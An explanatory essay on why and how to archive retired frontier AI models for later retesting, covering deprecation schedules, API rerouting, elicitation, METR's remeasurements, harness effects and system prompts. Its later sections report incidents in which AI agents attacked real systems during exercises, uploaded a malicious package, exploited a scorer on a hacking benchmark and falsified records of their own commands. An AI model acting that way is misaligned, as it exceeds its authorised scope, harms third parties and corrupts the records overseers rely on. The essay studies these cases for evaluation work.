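# Archiving Frontier AI Models for Later Testing

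## What a model snapshot is and why models disappear

Archiving a frontier AI model means keeping it after its developer has stopped offering it, in a form that someone can run and test again years later. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Few people have a copy of one. Most users send text to the developer's computers through a chat application or an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and get text back. Once the developer ends that service, nobody outside the company can test the model, even if the company still has every file.

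### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user of a chat application asks whether two cleaning products are safe to use together, and wants a link to the manufacturer's safety sheet. The question first goes through a safeguard layer, which is software outside the model that filters, blocks or monitors inputs and outputs. A filter meant to catch attempts to make toxic gas might well block this question. If the question gets through, the application puts a system prompt in front of it. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, usually hidden from the user, on matters such as tone, the current date and what to refuse.

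The combined text then goes to the model. A model consists mostly of weights, which are learned numbers, often many billions. Together with the model's architecture, they determine how it turns input into output. The computer splits the text into short pieces called tokens and uses the weights to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

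Running a trained model in this way is called inference, and someone has to choose the inference settings. These include the numerical precision of the arithmetic, how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, the context length (how much text it can take in at once), and the sampling temperature, which controls how often the computer picks a token other than the most likely one. Outside testers can change fewer of these settings than they used to. Google deprecated the temperature setting in its Gemini API in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026.

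Getting the safety sheet also requires a scaffold, the program that lets a model use tools, keep notes and take many steps. The model produces a search request in a fixed format. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text, and inference starts again on the longer text. The finished answer goes through the safeguard layer once more before the user sees it.

The developer can change the filter, the system prompt, the settings or the scaffold at any time without touching the weights, and the same question may then get a different answer. A snapshot is a stored record of a model as it stood on a given date, so a complete snapshot includes the weights and everything around them that shaped the model's behaviour. Developers save the weights many times during training, and a checkpoint is the weights as saved at one of those moments or after training has ended. For the request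 above, a weights-only archive would keep the part that produced the sentences but lose the filter, the hidden instructions and the search.

### Deprecated, retired, deleted, released

Deprecation is a developer's notice that it will retire a model. Retirement is the end of access, when requests stop working. The developer may then destroy the weights (deletion) or keep them (preservation). Access means that someone can run the model, perhaps only a few approved testers, while public release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. A developer can retire a model and still preserve its weights, as Anthropic has committed to do, and it could preserve them for decades without letting any outsider run the model.

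A retired model may still be available to some customers or on other platforms. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, but says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that date. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply to the platforms Anthropic operates, while Amazon Bedrock and Google follow their own schedules for the Claude models they host.

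Developers have also used the word "deprecated" in different ways, which can confuse readers of older documents. The vale.rocks essay *AI Model History is Being Lost* notes that OpenAI called models "deprecated" once nobody could use them, while Anthropic used the word for models that only existing users could still reach. Anthropic still used that definition in May 2026, in an earlier version of *Model deprecations*. By November it had changed the meaning to a model that still works but that Anthropic no longer recommends. OpenAI now applies the word to a model that has an announced shutdown date and remains available to customers until then. In September 2026, Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had not used them before and stated that the models were "not deprecated", although they closely matched the definition Anthropic was using in May.

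### How quickly models go

The table below gives the working life of ten models. The OpenAI and Anthropic dates come from the companies' deprecation pages as of mid-November 2026. The Google dates come from *Gemini deprecations*, Google's release notes and, for announcements after October, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes those notes. The start date for each OpenAI and Anthropic model is the one in its full name, which can be a few days before its release.

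| Model | Start | End of access under that name | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months |
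| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 9 weeks |

Models typically last a year or two. Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most of its models around a year after release. The two shortest-lived models in the table are both recent Google models, and Google described one of them, Argon, in October as its most capable model. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but Argon shows that a flagship can now be retired within a few months.

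Providers also retire models in batches. OpenAI's shutdown of 11 December 2026 covers GPT-5, three other models of the GPT-5 family, o3 and o3-pro. Versions of these models that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) follow the same schedule. Even the newest models have short guarantees. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's longest commitment for any current model was not to retire it before 9 November 2027.

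Testers may have little warning to finish a study before a model is retired. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google announced Argon's retirement two weeks ahead, and its release notes list the deprecation of Gemini 3.7 Flash on the day the model stopped responding.

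The developers' stated reasons are mostly practical. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. OpenAI told customers in an email, reproduced in the OpenAI forum post *Deprecation notice*, that it aimed to improve reliability and simplify model selection. The vale.rocks essay suggests that developers may also have legal and reputational reasons to withdraw an old model if it reproduces copyrighted text or lacks the safeguards of later ones. This incentive is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence from inside the companies that it drove any particular retirement.

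### A name is not a snapshot

A program that requests a retired model normally gets an error. On Google Cloud, for example, the request typically returns the standard "not found" code. In the Gemini API, however, Google has begun redirecting such requests to newer models. From 1 December 2026, it routes requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and bills them at the newer models' rates.

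Rerouting is convenient for a business because its software may keep working, but for a researcher it is worse than an error, which would stop the experiment. A rerouted request returns fluent text that the researcher may attribute to the wrong model. Someone who missed the announcement and repeated a 2025 test of Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-December 2026 could report that the model had improved, or had become more or less willing to refuse, when they had compared two different models.

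A developer can change which model an API name points to, even if the name includes a date. In May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and pointed the existing name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` at it, so a name dated 25 March led to a model from 6 May. Some API names, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, make it clear that the model can change, but the March name appeared to refer to a fixed version.

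### What outside testers lose

Model retirement can damage finished research, as one researcher's check of his own study shows. For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions*, Sarkar (2026) asked language models to pick out the rules and conditions in written prompts and measured whether identical requests gave the same structure each time. He took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 17 August he queried all fifteen models named in the study and found that ten had been retired, in two waves on 16 June and 15 July. Those ten included four of the eight models in his main results, one of which had ranked second.

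All ten were open models, whose developers (Google, Mistral, MiniMax, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot) publish the weights, and Sarkar had used them through a single commercial hosting service. The audit therefore doesn't measure how fast OpenAI or Anthropic withdraw their closed models, and one provider's removals over one summer are weak evidence about hosting services in general. The loss is also milder than when a closed model is withdrawn, because a team with enough hardware could still download the published weights and run them. But this would not quite restore the study. Sarkar had requested models by name and could not verify which weights the service ran, so if a new run on downloaded weights gave different results, nobody could be sure why.

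Retiring a model can prevent researchers from checking earlier results. An earlier version of Sarkar's study called DeepSeek's models structurally inaccessible after one of them returned nothing in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later found that his own software cut off any request after 60 seconds. This is the most likely explanation, since the model reasons at length before it answers. He could have checked in a few minutes on the original service, but the model had been retired there, so he withdrew the claim and left the cause unresolved. Much of the remaining analysis survived only because he had saved 293 raw outputs. Researchers can reanalyze saved outputs, but they need the model itself to test a new prompt.

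Users cannot download closed models. Sarkar cites a 2024 comment in *Nature Communications* by Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich, who found that they could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003. Readers could still inspect the data and code, but nobody could repeat the process that generated the data.

vale.rocks makes the same complaint about the history of the field as a whole. The essay's main example is the model behind the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, a tuned version of GPT-3.5, which survives for the public in papers, news reports and memory. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a new benchmark on it or check an old claim about it. The essayist is gloomy about remedies: companies have little reason to publish old weights, and demand for a paid archive may be too small to support one. In places the essay treats a retired model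 as a lost one, which goes further than its evidence, since the end of public access does not show that OpenAI has deleted anything. Its strongest argument does not depend on that point. Researchers will later discover characteristics of AI models that nobody thinks to look for today, and will then want to know whether the older models had them.

Anti-doping bodies face much the same problem, because laboratories often learn to detect a drug only after athletes have begun to use it. They therefore store athletes' urine and blood samples for up to ten years and reanalyse some of them when better methods arrive. The International Olympic Committee did this with samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games and disqualified medallists who had passed every test at the time. Each analysis uses up part of a sample, so laboratories have to ration retests. AI models do not have this limit, because running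 a model does not change its weights. An archive that keeps the weights can test the same model as many times as someone will pay for the computing.

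## What testing an old model again can show

Repeat tests take computing time and expert labour, so being able to run them is not enough to justify an archive. The case for an archive rests on four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The claims are that evaluators miss things when they test a model at release, that their methods improve afterwards, that later results can still matter once the model is no longer in use, and that new tests could reveal things that the model's records, mainly transcripts and published reports, do not.

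### What evaluators miss at release

Outside evaluators cannot test every new model. METR, an independent research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running page of results, that its capacity is limited, so it may publish a measurement some time after a model's release or skip the model. If a model is available for only eight or nine weeks, as two Google models were in 2026, independent evaluators may never test it.

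Developers test earlier and with fuller access, but they also miss things. Anthropic (2026) assessed four security incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to run offline but had internet access because of a configuration error. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of a real network and had no solution within its intended scope. It has since added one.

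The fourth incident took much longer to find. It happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, after a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The model involved was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, so an archive of only released versions would not contain it.

### Two different questions about the same weights

Someone who restores an old model can run two different tests. A retest as deployed uses the whole original system, including its safeguard layer and scaffold, and shows what users could get from it at the time. A retest with later methods applies newer scaffolds and techniques to the old weights to show what the model could have been made to do.

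Suppose evaluators in 2029 test a chat assistant from 2026 on 100 exercises in breaking into practice networks, and treat 20 successes as the danger line. They first run the original product, with its filter on and a limit of 50 steps per task, and it solves three. They then remove the filter and put the same weights into a 2029 scaffold that lets the model keep notes and try again for days, and it solves 40. Both results are correct, though only the second crosses the danger line. An ordinary user in 2026 could have got little help from the model, while a thief with a copy of the weights could eventually have got a great deal. A paying API customer falls in between, able to write a better scaffold but not to switch off the filter.

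Anthropic's incidents have the same structure. The models ran without the cyber safeguards in its released products, as is normal in such evaluations. Anthropic later checked the classifiers (automated filters) it uses with Claude Fable 5 and concluded that they would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. The weights could carry out attacks that a product with those filters would probably have stopped.

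Retesting an old model with later methods has no natural stopping point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that evaluators match the effort a motivated bad actor would make, through fine-tuning, better prompts or more computing at inference. But it accepts that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, and it leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

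An evaluator in 2030 will have techniques that no attacker had in 2026. If every technique counts, almost any model may eventually look as though its developer released it recklessly. Which techniques evaluators should use depends on the purpose of the test. To judge the developer's decision to release the model, they should use only methods that a well-resourced outsider could have had while the model was available. The newest methods are appropriate when the worry is that someone still has a copy of the weights.

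### How far a fixed model's score can move

Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers could improve a trained model's capabilities without expensive retraining. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that if a developer releases a model widely without serious elicitation, a technique discovered later may reveal that the model's safeguards were insufficient.

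METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) offers a fairly clean comparison for judging how large these effects are in newer models, because METR ran five models on the same tasks with both its old and new testing software. METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The older software, Vivaria, was METR's own, and the newer one, Inspect, comes from the UK AI Security Institute.

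| Model | Horizon under Vivaria | Horizon under Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

Most of these differences could be noise. When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference, and both did better under the older software. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. On a larger set of tasks, three of the models got nearly the same horizon under both. The effect was modest here, though on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, the choice of scaffold has changed a score much more. Still, a newer scaffold may suit an old model less well than the one its testers used originally, so a careful retest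 would run both.

Help from newer models can also raise an old model's score. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B gained more on dangerous chemistry tasks when the experimenters could draw on a newer frontier model. This supports the claim that the danger from a fixed set of weights can grow over time. But such a gain is harder to interpret than one from a change of scaffold, because some of it may come from knowledge that the newer model supplied. In that case, the test measures what someone can now build from the old weights, which may be more than the weights contained.

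### METR's second measurement of old models

*Time Horizon 1.1* changed the software and also enlarged METR's set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because some tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested older models on the new set.

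Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and records whether it succeeds. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time a human needs. The curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)), where t is the human time and a and b are fitted constants. The horizon is the human time at which the chance of success is one half. This happens when a = b log t, so the horizon is e^(a/b).

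Seven of the models that METR remeasured appear below, with the confidence intervals in brackets. All values are in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
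| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. That rise is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and the main benefit of the second measurement was a narrower interval. The new estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, however, is below its entire old interval. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new set of tasks probably has a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the 2025 and 2026 scales do not measure quite the same thing.

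This is why METR had to run the old models again. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as the November 2023 GPT-4's on the old tasks and 89 times as long on the new ones. If GPT-4 had been unavailable and METR had compared its old value with Opus 4.5's new one, the ratio would have been 38, less than half the ratio on the new tasks, because the two values came from different task sets. Estimates on the new tasks were lower for older models and higher for recent ones, which shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

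METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 models on its old list, partly because some were no longer publicly available, though it doesn't say how many. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and others because they had been so far from the frontier at release that new values were unlikely to change the trend. An archive would have solved only the availability problem. METR ran two models, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew them.

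METR kept the old values for the three earliest models and joined the two series. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, so joining them made little difference to the headline figure here. METR could not have known that in advance for a model it could not run.

The problem will come back. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models succeed at almost everything in it, and calls for longer tasks. Longer tasks alone would show little about a model that already fails at ten-minute ones, but METR also revised existing tasks last time. By the next update, some of the models may be unavailable. OpenAI is about to retire GPT-5 and o3, and Anthropic has already retired Claude Opus 4.1, which has no result on the new tasks in METR's January list.

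### Tests that the old model cannot have seen

An old model cannot have trained on a test written after its weights were final. This matters because developers train on enormous amounts of public text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. If a model finalized in 2026 and a model released in 2030 both take a test written in 2029, only the newer one might have trained on it, so the comparison could make that model look more capable than it is unless the test is kept private.

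This works only if the content of the test is newer than the model. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, a collection it already had, because they had since passed its quality checks. They were new to the measurement, but a task added this way can still be older than the model.

Live web access removes the advantage, because the model can look up what it never saw in training. Agents did this during the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which they attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face when they were supposed to be solving ExploitGym, a published set of hacking exercises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they read the paper that describes the exercises and worked out how the test generated its secret answers. They also concluded from the paper that a scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, but OpenAI's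 version did not include that check.

Evaluators who retest a model with later methods can disconnect it from the web. To retest a product with web search as it was deployed, they would have to supply a frozen copy of the web from before the test appeared, so that the model couldn't look the test up. Further training on recent text would cause the same problem, because the model could learn the test's contents from that text.

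### Why a late result still matters

A model retired from one platform may still be running on another, and people go on relying on what its developer said about it, so new findings about it can still matter. A model with no remaining users, no stray copies and no models derived from it is unlikely to harm anyone, and a new finding about it would mostly interest historians. Developers might also be more careful at release if they expected later tests, although that is speculation.

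Anthropic's incidents show that retesting a model can overturn a published safety finding. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, saying that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. The evidence for this was largely Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts. Anthropic later tested this explanation by resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence it sees.

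The explanation did not fit Mythos 5 well. When Anthropic made it clearer that the network was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not change meaningfully. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often once the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Anthropic ran these tests again within months and still had the models, but anyone who has the same doubt in 2030 will need the weights to test it.

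A model's successor is a poor guide to what the older model did. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Someone who had only the newer models would have underestimated Mythos 5's rate by more than half. These figures need some caution, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. For decisions about today's products, testing current models is usually more useful, and testers with little time are right to put them first.

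Old models also help to explain newer ones. A company may fine-tune a model into several products or use its output to train the next generation. If one of these descendants has a fault, testing the original model can show whether the fault was inherited. Anthropic searched production models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found no single cause, but the behaviour had generally become rarer over time, and the newest models had the lowest rates on a newly written evaluation. Outsiders would need the older models too to check that trend.

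Evaluators' judgements can also come into question later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR, which had a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive internal data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Testing the models again could help settle what they were able to do. It would help less with the rest of such a dispute, because the risk from automated research also depends on how a company's staff use a model.

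Judgements about the pace of progress depend heavily on old models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) recounts METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure is a ratio of two rates, so an error in the older models' scores would distort it just as an error in the newer models' scores would.

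Open-weight models, which anyone can keep, are good for developing methods and can suggest what to look for in closed models, but the findings still need checking on the closed models themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), for example, studies how dangerous open models could be without their safeguards. In two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, it finds that the gap between the safeguarded and the unsafeguarded model widens with size. But it warns that two families are too few to establish a general pattern, and that the models had only limited safeguards to begin with. The finding may not hold for a closed model with different training and a stronger safeguard layer. vale.rocks similarly notes that a replica such as EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, an open imitation of OpenAI's GPT models, is a different model and does not preserve the original.

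### What transcripts can and cannot answer

Good records make some reruns unnecessary. METR calculates time horizons from stored passes and failures, so it could recalculate them without running any models when it examined its statistical choices in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A fix it made that March lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Anthropic could likewise check whether its new monitoring systems would have caught the incidents, because the monitors need only the transcripts. If better tools for reading transcripts arrive in 2030, investigators can use them on transcripts from 2026.

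The Hugging Face investigation shows the extent of this. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

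METR estimates that this material covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the period it studied. The material was enough to reconstruct who did what and when, and to establish that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. It had gaps, partly because resets had wiped some activity. Agents had also falsified the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR relied on AI agents for most of the reading, and it describes them as often unreliable.

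METR could not prompt the model responsible, an internal research model that OpenAI called highly persistent. About 95% of the agents were copies of it. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So OpenAI had apparently preserved the model but given nobody access to it. METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents, and used it to analyse the transcripts.

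With access to the main model, METR could have changed one condition at a time. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and METR concluded that this drove them to explore. Investigators could give the same model a solvable task and count how often it still cheated. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents took orders from one another because they had learned to collaborate in training. Investigators could test this by sending a single agent the same orders from a supposed colleague, a stranger and an unidentified sender. METR also had several possible explanations for why agents tried to disguise their actions in the transcripts but left their reasoning visible, and could not tell which was right.

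A transcript also records only one of many possible outcomes. METR describes an agent that vetoed another's plan to email an outsider because it would be social engineering, but the transcript can't show whether that was a stable limit or luck. Anthropic could test this for an internal research model that had called off an attack after recognising that its target was real. When Anthropic ran the model again from points in that transcript, it carried on attacking in most of the runs, although the transcript alone had made its decision to stop look like a reassuring safeguard.

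A rerun could not recreate four days of traffic among 1,200 agents or fill the gaps in the original record, and it would need an environment in which the model could do no damage. OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave some questions out of the investigation. One was whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and investigators would need a preserved model to find out. Another was how the behaviour arose in training. To answer that, investigators would need earlier checkpoints and the training records as well as the final weights.

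## What a complete snapshot contains

An archive needs more than the final weights, though they are its largest file. Someone who restored only the weights in 2030 could not tell what system users had been talking to in 2026. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues describe three problems that stop researchers from drawing firm conclusions about closed models, and an archive should solve all three.

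The versioning problem is that a model's name can come to refer to a different system, as some API names have. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising primes, on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The credit assignment problem is that a tester can't tell whether the language model or another part of the system produced a given behaviour. The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns only text, which hides, for example, the probability the model assigned to each alternative answer.

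If a developer solved only the versioning problem, researchers could evaluate the product as a whole but could not explain its behavior. Retesting a model as deployed has roughly the same limit. To find out what the weights can do, a tester has to run them outside the product, which requires the weights and enough documentation to use them.

### Weights, architecture and tokenizer

A weights file is a very long list of numbers arranged in tables. A much smaller configuration file describes the architecture, meaning the number of layers, the size of each table and the order in which the computer uses them. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, and the model receives only those numbers. With the wrong tokenizer, "water" might reach the model as the number for "seven", and the output would be nonsense. A nearly correct tokenizer could do more damage to a study, because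 the model might still write fluent text but score lower, which would make the error harder to notice.

The archive also needs the chat format, which is the set of markers that separate the system prompt, the user's turn and the model's reply. Developers train each chat model on a particular format, so a restored model may behave oddly if it is prompted in a different one.

Michaelov and colleagues call a model open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights and tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and get the full set of output probabilities. These items are a sensible minimum for the core of an archive, even if the developer never publishes any of them.

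Small models already come in packages of this kind. Gatere (2026), in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, adapted a speech recogniser of about 637 million parameters (weights) to Kikuyu and Dholuo. NVIDIA's NeMo format packs the weights, configuration and tokenizer into one file, which a compatible version of the NeMo software can restore. But Gatere's models also take a language code as input, and the Kikuyu model uses the code for Kenyan Swahili because Gatere started from a model trained with that code. Someone who restored the Kikuyu model and set the language to Kikuyu would be running it in a way it wasn't trained for.

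### Numerical precision

Computers commonly store each weight in two bytes, but a provider can round the weights to one byte or less, which is called quantization, so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Michaelov and colleagues list quantization, along with hardware and software versions, as a substantial source of irreproducible results, and say that providers of closed models rarely if ever disclose such details.

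An archive should keep both the original weights and the rounded ones, with a note of which layers the developer left at higher precision and which copy served which product. Rounding can't be undone, so a later tester who has only the rounded weights lacks the more exact numbers, which are the better starting point for fine-tuning. If the archive holds only the originals, the tester has to guess how the developer rounded them. Even with both copies, the same file can give slightly different numbers on different machines.

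### Inference code and settings

The inference code loads the weights and runs the model. It depends on particular versions of other software, so it is practical to keep a container image, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The settings fit in a short text file, but they can change a result greatly.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, ran GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at six levels of reasoning effort and in two harnesses (its word for scaffolds), and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

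| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, changing just the reasoning setting from low to max raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, so a later tester who had lost the original setting could not estimate it by assuming that more reasoning always helps.

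The record should give the default for each setting in each product, the range users could choose from, and the dates of any changes. It should also describe the decoding method, which is the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues note that closed services generally do not disclose this method, although it substantially affects the generated text.

### Scaffolds, tools and memory

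The two columns in the table show results from the same model, puzzles and day. ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. In the Standard harness, Astra carries information forward through visible notes that it writes each turn. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the record grows too long, replaces older material with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. On the games it solved in both, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

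OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, and the headline result came from changing both settings at once. But ARC Prize's independent figures for Astra show an even larger gap in the same direction.

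Without a record of which harness produced each score, people soon compare scores that aren't comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. Journalists made this mistake within days, so a researcher in 2030 with only a table of scores would have little chance of avoiding it.

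Outsiders can save only part of this. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, so anyone can keep the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter depends on software that runs at OpenAI and preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Only OpenAI can archive that software, and once OpenAI shuts it down, the public part of the adapter will have nothing to connect to.

For a model that uses tools, the archive needs the definitions that describe each tool to the model, the tools' code, and an image of the computer environment where they ran. In a third ARC-AGI-3 harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run programs, and for one maze game it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

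Memory is harder to preserve. Some chat products draw on each user's earlier conversations, so two people using the same model may get different answers. A custodian could keep the memory software and a few invented user histories, but probably shouldn't keep the memories stored about real users.

### System prompts and their dates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much a system prompt can change a model's behavior. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and counted how often its answer gave no help with the harm. The figure was 94.67% through the API without a system prompt, and 99.53% on claude.ai with a near-final version of the prompt that Anthropic planned to use at launch. The share of harmful answers therefore fell from about one in 19 to one in 213. The prompt also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 0.34%.

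The system prompt also changed how the models ranked. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worst of the five models Anthropic compared. On claude.ai, it tied with Fable 5 for best, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In longer conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time without the prompt and 100% with it. A tester who had the weights but not the prompt might wrongly conclude that the chat assistant Anthropic released behaved unusually badly.

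Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps and keeps the older ones online. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes a public collection he built from these prompts. In the collection, anyone can compare successive versions and see that Anthropic changed the prompt for Claude Opus 4 twice, and the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 once, without changing either model's version number. The prompt for Fable 5.1 has a long new section of instructions not to reproduce song lyrics. If someone later wanted to know whether Fable 5.1 had memorised lyrics, its refusals on claude.ai would not answer the question, because the prompt may have caused them.

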